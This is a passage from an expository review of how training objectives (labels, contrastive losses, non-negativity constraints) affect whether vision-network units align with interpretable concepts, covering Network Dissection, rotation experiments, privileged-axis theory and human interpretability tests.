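where s⁺ is a positive key's product with the query divided by τ, s⁻ is the same for a negative key, and the sums run over all pairs of a positive and a negative. The loss is small when every positive is closer to the query than every negative. With a single positive it equals the MoCo loss, so the 0% network is simply MoCo v2.

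A sixth ResNet-50 was trained on all the labels with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. The scores below are out of 100. COCO is a second, harder detection test.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy, frozen features | VOC detection | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, 0% labels | 71.1 | 82.5 | 39.0 |
| Contrastive, 10% | 72.0 | 82.6 | 39.3 |
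| Contrastive, 30% | 75.1 | 82.8 | 39.6 |
| Contrastive, 60% | 76.2 | 82.9 | 39.8 |
| Contrastive, 100% | 76.4 | 82.8 | 39.6 |
| Cross-entropy, 100% | 76.5 | 81.3 | 38.2 |

Dai and colleagues then dissected conv5, the last convolutional stage, in all six networks. The network trained with 10% of the labels had the most unique detectors, but the number of unique detectors showed no clear trend with the share of labels. The total number of detectors rose steadily with that share. However, the label-free network had more detectors in total than the cross-entropy network, which had trained on every label. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels "are not critical to network interpretability".

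They discuss these totals but not how the detectors divide between objects and textures, so they don't address the other half of the 2017 finding, that self-supervised networks had mostly texture units.

### Labels, loss and training length

The 2017 comparison could not separate the effect of labels from the effect of the loss, because every network with labels had trained on classification and every network without them had trained on some other task. UniMoCo largely separates the two. Its five contrastive networks share their photographs, architecture and type of loss, and they and the sixth network, trained with cross-entropy, all use batch normalization. Among the contrastive networks, those trained with more labels had more detectors, so labels seem to increase at least the total number. Of the two networks that used every label, the contrastive one had more detectors than the cross-entropy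 one, so something other than the labels must explain that difference.

The loss is the obvious explanation, but the cross-entropy network may have differed in other ways. Dai and colleagues do not report how long it was trained or how its training images were augmented. Supervised training of a ResNet-50 at that time usually took about 90 epochs, far fewer than 800. Training length clearly affects accuracy, since the contrastive network with all the labels reached 74.6% after 200 epochs and 76.4% after 800.

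The extent of training can matter for units too. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet labels, one more extensively than the other. The less trained network used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. The other had learned a separate concept for the dog. If longer training makes units more specific in this way, it could change a detector count even when the labels and the loss stay the same.

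Conv5 is also further from the loss in the contrastive networks than in an ordinary classification ResNet, where it feeds almost directly into the class scores. The contrastive networks have two extra layers between conv5 and the loss during training, which researchers discard afterwards. These layers may absorb some of the specialisation that had hurt the last layers of the older self-supervised networks.

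Dai and colleagues report only one network for each share of labels, with no repeats from different random starting weights, so the peak in unique detectors at 10% could easily be due to chance. The steady rise in total detectors across five networks is less likely to be due to chance, though repeat runs would show how much the total varies.

### Why the total and unique counts disagree

The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and Broden has 1,197 concepts. Once the easier concepts each have a detector, additional detectors will often repeat those concepts, which raises the total number of detectors but not the number of unique concepts detected.

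ImageNet's many dog breeds could plausibly explain why more labels brought more detectors without a wider range of concepts. A network trained to tell the breeds apart may devote many units to dogs. Network Dissection would label most of these "dog", adding many detectors but only one concept. Dai and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They suggest a different reason. A unit may pass the cut-off for several concepts, and the method records only the best one, so some concepts go uncounted. This is true, and it makes the unique count too low in general, but it could explain why that count failed to rise with the total only if the number of uncounted concepts grew as labels were added.

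A network can have many more detectors than distinct concepts detected. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used Network Dissection to score 512 directions in a ResNet-18, each a learned combination of units. It found 407 detectors for 269 concepts, so more than a third of the detectors repeated a concept. Of the 269 concepts, 165 were scenes and only 66 were objects.

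Zhou and colleagues had preferred the unique count, but Dai and colleagues favour the total because it follows detection performance more closely. The comparison between the two losses fits this pattern, since the label-free network had both a higher total and better detection performance than the cross-entropy network. But the cross-entropy network had higher ImageNet accuracy, and COCO detection peaked at 60% labels while the total kept rising. Six networks are also too few to establish which count is the better guide.

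### Face and scene units in AlexNet

AlexNet allows a closer comparison with the networks of 2017. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels. They used Barlow Twins, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same image while making the numbers in the output as independent of one another as possible. Barlow Twins has no negative keys, but Prince and colleagues argue that it works much like a contrastive method.

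They borrowed their test from brain research, where scientists find face-selective regions by comparing responses to faces with responses to other things. They showed the network images of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and used a statistical test to find units that responded more to one category than to the others. In fc6, the layer above conv5, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. The figure for an untrained AlexNet was 14.6%, but its units were much less selective and, unlike the trained network's units, did not keep their preferences on a second set of images.

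Prince and colleagues also tested the effect of removing units, which had not been done for the self-supervised networks of 2017. They trained a simple classifier on the frozen network to recognise ImageNet's classes, then set all the face-selective units to zero. Top-five accuracy on the ten worst-affected classes fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. Removing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern.

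This is good evidence that the units matter for recognition, and it partly meets Freiesleben's causal condition. However, the evidence applies to groups of units, and "face unit" is a loose name for these units. Several of the worst-affected classes were dog breeds, and others, such as "seat belt" and "cradle", often have people in the picture.

The test is also easier to pass than Network Dissection's. A unit needs only a reliably higher average response to faces than to four other categories, so it may also respond to many things the test leaves out. We can't infer from the 35.7% how many detectors Network Dissection would have found in this network. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels also had selective units for the same categories. Prince and colleagues wanted to explain regions of the human brain, not to rank training methods. Their result shows that such units can form without labels,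 but not that labels make no difference.

### Units that recur across networks

If labels are unnecessary, some of the same units should appear in networks trained with and without them. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) looked for such units in five recognition networks. One was trained on ImageNet labels and another, CLIP, on captioned images. Two were trained with DINO, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing average of itself on different crops of an image. The fifth was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which fills in hidden parts of an image.

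The search needs no list of concepts. An image generator produces 1,600 pictures, and the program records the activation map of every unit in the generator and in each recognition network. It then correlates each generator unit's map with each recognition unit's map over all pictures and positions. Two units match if each is among the other's five most correlated units. The program treats a generator unit with a match in every recognition network as a shared concept, and it merges units that duplicate each other.

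About 50 concepts typically emerged for a given set of networks and pictures. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, they included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. Other concepts were less like objects, such as contours, shading and skin tone. To check that the matches carried information, Dravid and colleagues used them to help the generator reproduce real photographs. Reconstruction quality rose from 13.99 to 15.06 decibels with matches from DINO alone, and to 15.42 with matches from all five networks.

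The method compares single units without rotating or combining them, so some features must be axis-aligned in much the same way whether or not training used human labels. But 50 concepts are few for networks with thousands of units each. A unit can also be among another's nearest neighbours despite a weak correlation, if the alternatives are weaker. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, point out that the method neither measures how similar two networks are overall nor finds the units that make them different. The method could return the same 50 concepts for two networks whose remaining units had little in common.

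### Concept labels in vision transformers

Most newer comparisons use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of blocks, where each patch can use information from every other patch. Each position in the list acts as a unit, since its values across the patches form a map.

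Researchers often label these units with CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced to avoid the need for annotated images. CLIP can score how well any word fits any picture. The method searches 20,000 common English words for the one that best fits the pictures to which a unit responds strongly, with a correction for words that fit almost everything. It therefore isn't limited to Broden's vocabulary. However, it uses a unit's average activation over the whole picture, so unlike Network Dissection it doesn't check where in the picture the unit responds.

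Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to four transformers, each with 12 blocks and 768 units per block. One was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled set than the usual ImageNet. The others were DINOv2 (a successor to DINO), MAE and CLIP. In all four, colours dominated the first blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the last. The number of different concepts was under 100 in the early blocks and roughly doubled in later ones. The label-trained network tended to have the most concepts and MAE the fewest.

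The early blocks had about as many labelled units as the late ones but fewer unique labels, because more units shared the same label. In the label-trained network's first block, for example, 19 units were labelled "green".

The ranking of the networks depends heavily on the cut-off. Dorszewski and colleagues kept the units that scored above their block's average, a rule that makes the totals nearly equal by design and left roughly 310 to 330 units per block in every network. The rule was also stricter for DINOv2, whose average cut-off was 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the other three. They say that DINOv2 would stand out as having more concepts if one fixed cut-off were used. The label-trained network's lead over DINOv2 may therefore come from the rule.

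MAE's results are harder to attribute to the cut-off, which was the same as the label-trained network's. MAE had the fewest concepts, and almost half its labelled units in the middle blocks were for textures and materials. It is trained to reconstruct pixels, as the inpainting network was, and Owens and colleagues had likewise found few object units when the training target was a summary of the image's own local patterns. DINOv2, by contrast, had a very high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things in its late blocks, as the label-trained network did. These differences suggest that "self-supervised" is too broad a category to predict what kinds of units a network will have.

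The labels are only moderately reliable. Oikarinen and Weng judged them a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeated the labelling many times on three networks, and on average a unit's most common label came up in only 51% to 67% of runs. Such random errors should affect all four transformers, so they are a bigger problem for small differences between them than for MAE's large share of textures.

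### Recent comparisons of DINO with label training

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tested DINOv2 and a label-trained transformer of the same design on 12 broad ImageNet categories. They used only the sign of each unit's value, positive or negative, and collected the units whose sign separated a category from the rest reasonably well. Together, these units detected 9 of the 12 categories in DINOv2 and 11 in the label-trained network. A picture from the category outscored one from outside it 83% of the time in DINOv2 and 98% of the time in the label-trained network, compared with 50% by chance.

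The two networks differ in training data as well as training objective, though Nalagatla and colleagues say that only the objective differs. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, and the label-trained network on ImageNet, which also supplied the test categories. The label-trained network had therefore learned from labels closely related to the test, so its lead, though real on these categories, may not extend to concepts that ImageNet's classes leave out.

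Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, removed concepts instead of counting them. Their features came from a second network, trained to re-express a transformer's computations through a few active features at a time, and are not single units of the transformer itself. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they suppressed the ten features most strongly linked to that class. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44% in the label-trained transformer, but only from 76% to 62% in DINO. DINO may spread each class over more features, so that suppressing ten has less effect. The second network may also have captured DINO's computations less well.

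Two further papers suggest that studying single units is a poor way to find out what such networks have learned. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that contrastive features are often highly polysemantic, meaning that one feature responds to several unrelated things. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a model rated how clearly a shared concept appeared in pictures generated for randomly selected units of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The units were substantially less interpretable than features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features with few active at a time. Neither result includes a comparison with a label-trained network, so the mixing may be just as common in those networks.

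DINO also holds some information about objects in its attention maps rather than its units, so counting unit detectors would miss it. These maps record how much each image patch draws on the others. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites a test that used them to outline objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. DINO's outlines had an IoU of 45.9% with the true ones, compared with 27.3% for a label-trained transformer of the same size. On this measure, DINO, which was trained without labels, represents objects more explicitly.

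## What a training objective can and cannot do to align features with single units

The number of detectors in a layer depends on which features the layer represents and whether they line up with single units. In 2017, Bau and colleagues separated these two factors by rotating a layer.

### The rotation experiment

At the time, the default view was that single units were no more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activation space. Earlier work had found that random weighted sums of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, a unit that responds to cars would be unremarkable, since almost any direction would match some concept. The alternative was that few directions match concepts, and that training aligns those directions with single units.

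To find out which was right, Bau and colleagues took conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places205 and multiplied its 256 activations at each position by a random orthogonal matrix Q. This rotates the activation vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight has a magnitude of about 1/16. They then ran Network Dissection on the new units.

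The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. On the default view, it should have matched different concepts but about as many of them. The number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The Places365 network lost more because it had more to begin with.

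The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ reverses it exactly. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated activations. They froze a Places365 AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, then reset the three layers above and retrained them on Places365. Accuracy was 51.9% with the ordinary activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A small difference is expected, because the first retrained layer computes weighted sums and can learn to undo Q.

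So a layer's alignment with units is separate from the information it contains, and must have its own cause. But all three rotated networks were trained on labels, so the experiment does not show whether self-supervised networks are less aligned.

### The rotation symmetry of the losses

An obvious candidate for the cause is the loss, but the common losses can't do the job alone. The contrastive loss used by MoCo depends on the network's outputs only through dot products between queries and keys. If R is a rotation, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, and

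(Rq)·(Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = q·k

Rotating every output vector in the same way therefore leaves the loss unchanged. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this holds whenever the loss depends only on such pairwise similarities or distances, as it does in most contrastive methods. If a network with a dog unit and a bus unit minimises the loss, so does one in which every unit responds to some mixture of the two.

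Classification with labels has the same freedom. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations z by a matrix W, which has one row of weights per class, to get the class scores. For any rotation Q,

Wz = (WQᵀ)(Qz)

so a network with rotated activations and correspondingly rotated weights gives the same scores, and the same cross-entropy loss. Training is free to choose either W or WQᵀ. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't break the tie, because rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues in fact treat cross-entropy as a special case of the contrastive loss, with a class's row of weights in the place of the positive key.

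Labels fix one set of axes, those of the class scores, but AlexNet has three layers of weights between conv5 and those scores.

Several of the older pretext tasks, including context prediction and sound prediction, were also classification problems. Their losses had the same symmetry as the loss of a network trained on ImageNet labels. The form of the loss therefore can't explain why networks trained on these pretext tasks had fewer detectors.

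### What makes the axes special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says a layer has a "privileged basis" when something makes features more likely to line up with its units. It adds that features often fail to line up even then.

In many layers the incentive comes from the activation function. ReLU, the most common one, acts on each unit separately and replaces negative activations with zero. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts from a two-layer network without an activation function, where the second layer can undo any rotation of the first, just as W did above, so no basis is special. A ReLU between the layers prevents this, because rotating before zeroing the negatives gives a different result from rotating afterwards. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that because the network's computation relies on activation functions,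 training may move activations towards or away from the directions those functions single out.

Two units are enough to see the effect. Suppose that a layer outputs (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for buses. Each unit responds to one thing, and the dot product is 0, which suits a loss that pushes dogs and buses apart. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives

- dogs: (0.71, 0.71)
- buses: (−0.71, 0.71)

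The dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as before, so a contrastive loss has the same value. But the second unit now responds equally to dogs and buses. If the layer ends in a ReLU, the layer can't output −0.71. The bus vector would become (0, 0.71), its dot product with the dog vector would rise to 0.5, and the loss would increase. For two vectors of length 1 with no negative entries, the only ways to get a dot product of 0 are the original arrangement and the one with the units swapped.

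Non-negativity determines which axes to use only because some pictures activate one unit and leave the other at zero. If the outputs were (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), a rotation of 20 degrees would keep every entry positive, so the rotated axes would also satisfy the constraint.

Whether the loss acts on the same layer as the ReLU also matters. If a is the activation of a dog unit and b that of a bus unit, the network could replace them with a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a. Neither mixture is ever negative, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the next layer can recover a and b with weighted sums. A contrastive loss on this layer would penalise the mixtures, because the dot product between a dog image (a = 1, b = 0) and a bus image (a = 0, b = 1) would rise from 0 to 1. A loss several layers later might not penalise them. AlexNet's conv5 is several layers before the loss, so its ReLU rules out most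 rotations but still allows other mixtures.

Encouraging sparsity, meaning that few units are active at a time, can also align features with single units. For example, a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations favours the vector (1, 0), which has one active unit and a sum of 1, over its rotated version (0.71, 0.71), which has two active units and a sum of about 1.41.

The training algorithm is another possible cause. The optimiser Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes even where the loss doesn't. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied a part of language models that has no element-wise activation function. Its units were still slightly more alike across separately trained models than random rotations of them were. This difference was close to zero before training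 and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one explanation, but they did not test its role.

### Recovering the factors behind an image

Theorists have studied how far a loss can determine whether features align with single units. They assume that an unknown process turns a short list of hidden factors, such as an object's position, size and colour, into the pixels of each picture. They then work out whether a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must have recovered those factors, and in what form. A network that recovers them "up to rotation" holds all of them, but a single unit may mix several. Recovery "up to permutation" is much stronger, because each factor then has its own unit, although the order is unknown.

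Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that contrastive learning recovers the factors that generate the images up to rotation (reflections included), under several assumptions. The factors form a vector z of length 1, and all directions are equally likely. Given z, the second view's factors z̃ have probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where a larger κ concentrates them more tightly around z. The proof also requires that different sets of factors always give different images and that the number of negative keys goes to infinity.

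The proof has three steps. First, with enough negatives, the loss measures the mismatch between this distribution and a distribution of the same form defined by the network's outputs. Second, the two distributions agree at the minimum, so the dot products of the outputs equal those of the true factors, apart from a constant. Third, a map that preserves all dot products must be a rotation or reflection.

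These are strong assumptions, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested what happens without them. They generated artificial data from ten factors and used linear regression to predict the factors from a trained network's outputs. The outputs explained 99.4% of the variance when the assumptions held, and more than 98% in each of eleven settings that violated them. But performance fell sharply when different pictures varied less than the two views of one picture.

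A second score tested whether the outputs were a permutation of the factors by correlating each factor with a single output. In three settings, this score was 44% to 60%, although linear regression recovered 99.6% to 99.7% of the variance. The networks had therefore kept almost all the information about the factors but spread it across their outputs. In each setting, either the true variation between views or the variation assumed by the loss followed a normal distribution that is unchanged by rotation.

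Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that a different loss can determine the axes. It replaces the dot product with a distance that isn't rotationally symmetric, such as the sum of the absolute differences along each axis. By that measure, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 apart, but only 1.41 apart after a 45-degree rotation, so rotating changes the loss. If the views scatter in a way that matches the distance, the network recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale. In a test where they did, the one-to-one score was 98.6%.

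The structure of the data can help too. When the factors lay in a box and the network's outputs were also confined to a box, the score was 99.8% even with the normal distribution, probably because a box isn't symmetric under rotation. Nobody can compute these scores for ImageNet, because the true factors of natural photographs are unknown.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for training with labels. They assume that each class has a central direction in the space of factors, that its pictures scatter around that direction, and that there are enough classes, spread widely enough. Under these assumptions, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy recovers the factors up to a linear map, which may stretch and skew them as well as rotate them.

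The theorem builds on DIET, a self-supervised method that gives every training image its own class. DIET uses the same cross-entropy loss as supervised classification, so replacing each image's index with a human label turns it into ordinary supervised training. The same line of proof covers both, and the theorem does not guarantee in either case that a factor will have its own unit.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, linear regression on the activations of a network trained on labels recovered 99.8% of the variance in the factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors and 65.5% with very tightly bunched classes. Reizinger and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to classify simple rendered objects. The labels did not include size, but a linear readout of the network's activations predicted it with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. In two networks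 trained on ImageNet labels, linear classifiers predicted most of the human-annotated factors tested better than chance, though Reizinger and colleagues caution that those annotations are probably not the true factors.

The theorems do little to explain the 2017 gap, because they describe ideal networks at the layer where the loss is applied, not conv5 of an AlexNet. Even in the ideal case, human labels guarantee no more alignment between features and single units than a contrastive loss does.

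### Non-negative contrastive learning

If the symmetry makes units hard to interpret, breaking it should make them easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a ReLU to the outputs of SimCLR, a contrastive method, without otherwise changing the loss. Since no output can be negative, the terms of a dot product can't cancel, so the dot product of two unrelated pictures is zero only if they share no active units.

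They proved that the best solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the units, and that each unit gives the probability of one hidden class. The proof assumes that the two views of a picture are independent draws from the same hidden class, and that every class has at least one picture that belongs to it alone. These pictures are the pure cases needed in the two-unit example.

With the ReLU, about 90% of the outputs were zero for any one picture, while the ordinary SimCLR outputs were almost never zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pictures that most activated an ordinary unit often came from very different classes, such as deer and airplanes. With the ReLU, the top pictures for a unit mostly came from the same class.

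Wang and colleagues also trained networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes and measured how much information each output gives about an image that the other outputs don't. The score rose from 0.88 to 7.43 for the best output and from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100. The average over all outputs barely changed (0.47 to 0.48), so the gain is concentrated in a minority of units.

Discarding units gives the clearest sign that the code has changed. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the remaining outputs.

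| Outputs kept | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 512 with the highest average activation | 66.5% | 68.9% |

Removing any three quarters of the ordinary network's outputs barely reduces its performance, as we would expect if each output carries a little information about every feature. The non-negative network's performance depends heavily on which quarter is kept.

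Making units more interpretable did not reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.2%. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on labels, a non-negative version of cross-entropy also raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%, though this gain does not show whether its units became more interpretable.

These gains concern the final outputs, which researchers usually discard after contrastive training. Wang and colleagues also compared units with dataset classes instead of Broden's concepts, so it is not known how many detectors Network Dissection would find in the layers below. Real photographs also share content across classes. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the example of blue sky behind both birds and planes. Matching two views of the same bird pushes the network to keep a sky feature, while contrasting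 a bird with a plane pushes it to drop that feature.

### Privileged axes in trained networks

In theory, features can align with single units but don't have to, so whether they do has to be checked in trained networks. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared brains with brains, networks with networks, and brains with networks. They found consistent axes in every case, even though the networks differed in architecture and learning objective. This fits with *Rosetta Neurons*, which matched single units between networks trained with and without labels, and makes it hard to argue that human labels cause features to align with units.

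De Varda and colleagues, who include Khosla, describe a test that resembles the 2017 rotation but needs no list of concepts. For each unit in one system, the test finds the most correlated unit in the other, then measures their correlation again on new inputs. It repeats this after rotating one system at random, and again after applying the rotation that makes the match as good as possible. A random rotation would not change the match if the units were arbitrary, and no rotation would improve it if they were perfectly placed.

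In language models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and the best rotation gave a much higher correlation than either. De Varda and colleagues report that in image networks and in the brain's perceptual areas, the original axes are much closer to the best ones. Meaningful units may therefore be unusually easy to find in image networks.

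However, an axis can recur across systems without meaning anything to people. De Varda and colleagues distinguish whether axes converge across systems from whether they carry content we can name. Khosla and colleagues' result concerns convergence, while detector counts concern nameable content. Two networks could have exactly the same units even if those units matched no concept labeled in Broden.

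*Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives the recurrence of axes from the constraints of the task. As de Varda and colleagues explain it, hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks trained on hard tasks end up more alike, down to their single units if the activation function acts on each unit separately. The objective would then influence alignment indirectly, through how many solutions it allows.

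Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes are useful. They trained 180 small networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and also rewarded each one for either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, and the difference grew with depth. They take this as evidence that certain axes help networks with ReLU-like functions. I would give this result less weight than they do, because their measure of alignment depends on the layer's overall content as well as its single units. A network rewarded for avoiding the reference may have lost useful features along with the axes.

 

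### Two claims about the objective

A training objective could shape a network's units by determining which concepts the network learns, or by determining whether single units represent those concepts. The evidence for the first effect is much better. Owens and colleagues changed only the target, from sound to visual textons, and most of the object units disappeared. The task-requirement hypothesis also concerns which concepts a network learns, since a task may require a concept without requiring a single unit to represent it.

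The symmetry argument shows that the usual losses cannot directly affect how features align with the axes of the layer where they act. They could still have an indirect effect through their interaction with ReLUs, the optimiser and the data. Other training choices also matter. For example, batch normalization removed many detectors from a network whose labels and loss stayed the same.

Detector counts alone can't separate the two claims, but counts under rotation could. Here are three invented networks:

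| Network | Random rotation | Original units | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 8 | 20 | 25 |

B and C have the same number of unique detectors, far fewer than A. B has learned as many concepts as A but aligned them poorly with single units, while C has learned few concepts but aligned them about as well as it could. The 2017 gap is mostly about alignment if self-supervised networks resemble B, and mostly about content if they resemble C. Net2Vec's weighted combinations are some evidence for B, but they could use any weights, whereas a rotation has to align all the concepts at once. The best rotation would also need testing on new images and on an untrained network, since a search over so many rotations will find some matches by chance.

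## Human tests of supervised and self-supervised models, 2023 to 2026

Network Dissection scores units only against the concepts labeled in the Broden dataset, so it can't detect a match with any other concept. Human tests don't need a list of concepts. People study pictures that show what a unit responds to, then predict how it will respond to new ones. If they predict well, they have learned something about the unit, even if they have no word for what it responds to.

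*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, measures the usefulness of an explanation as

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 80% of the time after studying the pictures and 50% of the time without them, the utility is 0.30. Subtracting the accuracy without pictures matters because people can sometimes predict well without understanding the unit.

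### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared the interpretability of units in nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant had to choose which of two new images, one from each extreme, activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test covered 767 units, with about 30 people judging each, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

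The team wanted to know whether bigger networks and bigger datasets make units easier to understand. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, an early design with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Seven learned from labels and two, both versions of CLIP, learned from captions, so none was purely self-supervised.

With real photographs as the explanation, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The CLIP networks did not stand out on average, but their later layers were clearly more interpretable than their early ones. This trend was much weaker in the same two designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that CLIP's larger dataset caused the trend, but its training on captions could also be responsible.

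The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. The team repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images, taking the more strongly activating image from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and accuracy fell sharply. People had learned what kinds of images activate a unit most strongly, but not how it responds in general. The 2016 hand counts had the same limitation.

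Participants can also choose correctly without identifying the right concept. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Most of its top images will show birds, so a participant who thinks the unit responds to birds will usually still choose correctly.

### An automated score for 835 networks

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and was trained to match human ratings. For each new image q, their method calculates

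Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

If q⁺ is the new image that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

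The scores correlated with the human results at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.82 across units. The team also used the scores to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and new participants confirmed the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored barely above chance.

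This survey can't settle how the training objective affects unit interpretability. Some of the 835 networks were first trained as masked autoencoders and others with captions, but all were at least fine-tuned on ImageNet, which changes the units. The main analyses also compare networks by accuracy, and layers by type, depth and width, rather than by training objective.

In the survey, Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 while it trained on ImageNet. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learned simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaced them with complex ones that people find harder to recognise. If so, a network full of clear texture units could score higher than one with many object units. The two-choice test measures whether people can understand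 a unit, whereas the 2017 finding was mainly about what the units respond to.

### Correct answers by elimination

Participants can also answer the two-choice test correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if they see corn among the weakly activating images, they can reject a new picture of corn. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by rerunning the test on two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to.

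People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. These figures estimate the second term of the utility formula. The ResNet-50 was slightly ahead in the 2023 study, at 83% against 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order.

The reversal means little by itself, because the original gap was only three points. The 6.4-point difference between the two baselines is a more serious problem, because it is larger than many of the differences such a test is meant to detect. The automated score probably has the same problem, since its formula also scores a new image higher for not resembling the weakly activating ones.

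### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Colin and colleagues designed a new test for six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labeled images. The other four are about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

The test does not use units. Colin and colleagues argue that single units often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model's image representation and tested its features instead. For ViT-B, the input e is the list of 768 activations for one patch of an image. The autoencoder computes

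z = Top38(W₁e + b₁)

ê = W₂z + b₂

W₁ turns the 768 activations into 7,680 feature values. Top38 keeps the 38 largest and sets the rest to zero. W₂ then uses those 38 to compute ê, an approximation of the original activations e, and training adjusts the weights to make ê as close to e as possible. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features for each patch, it reconstructs the activations best if each feature stands for something that recurs across many images. A feature usually combines the activations of many units.

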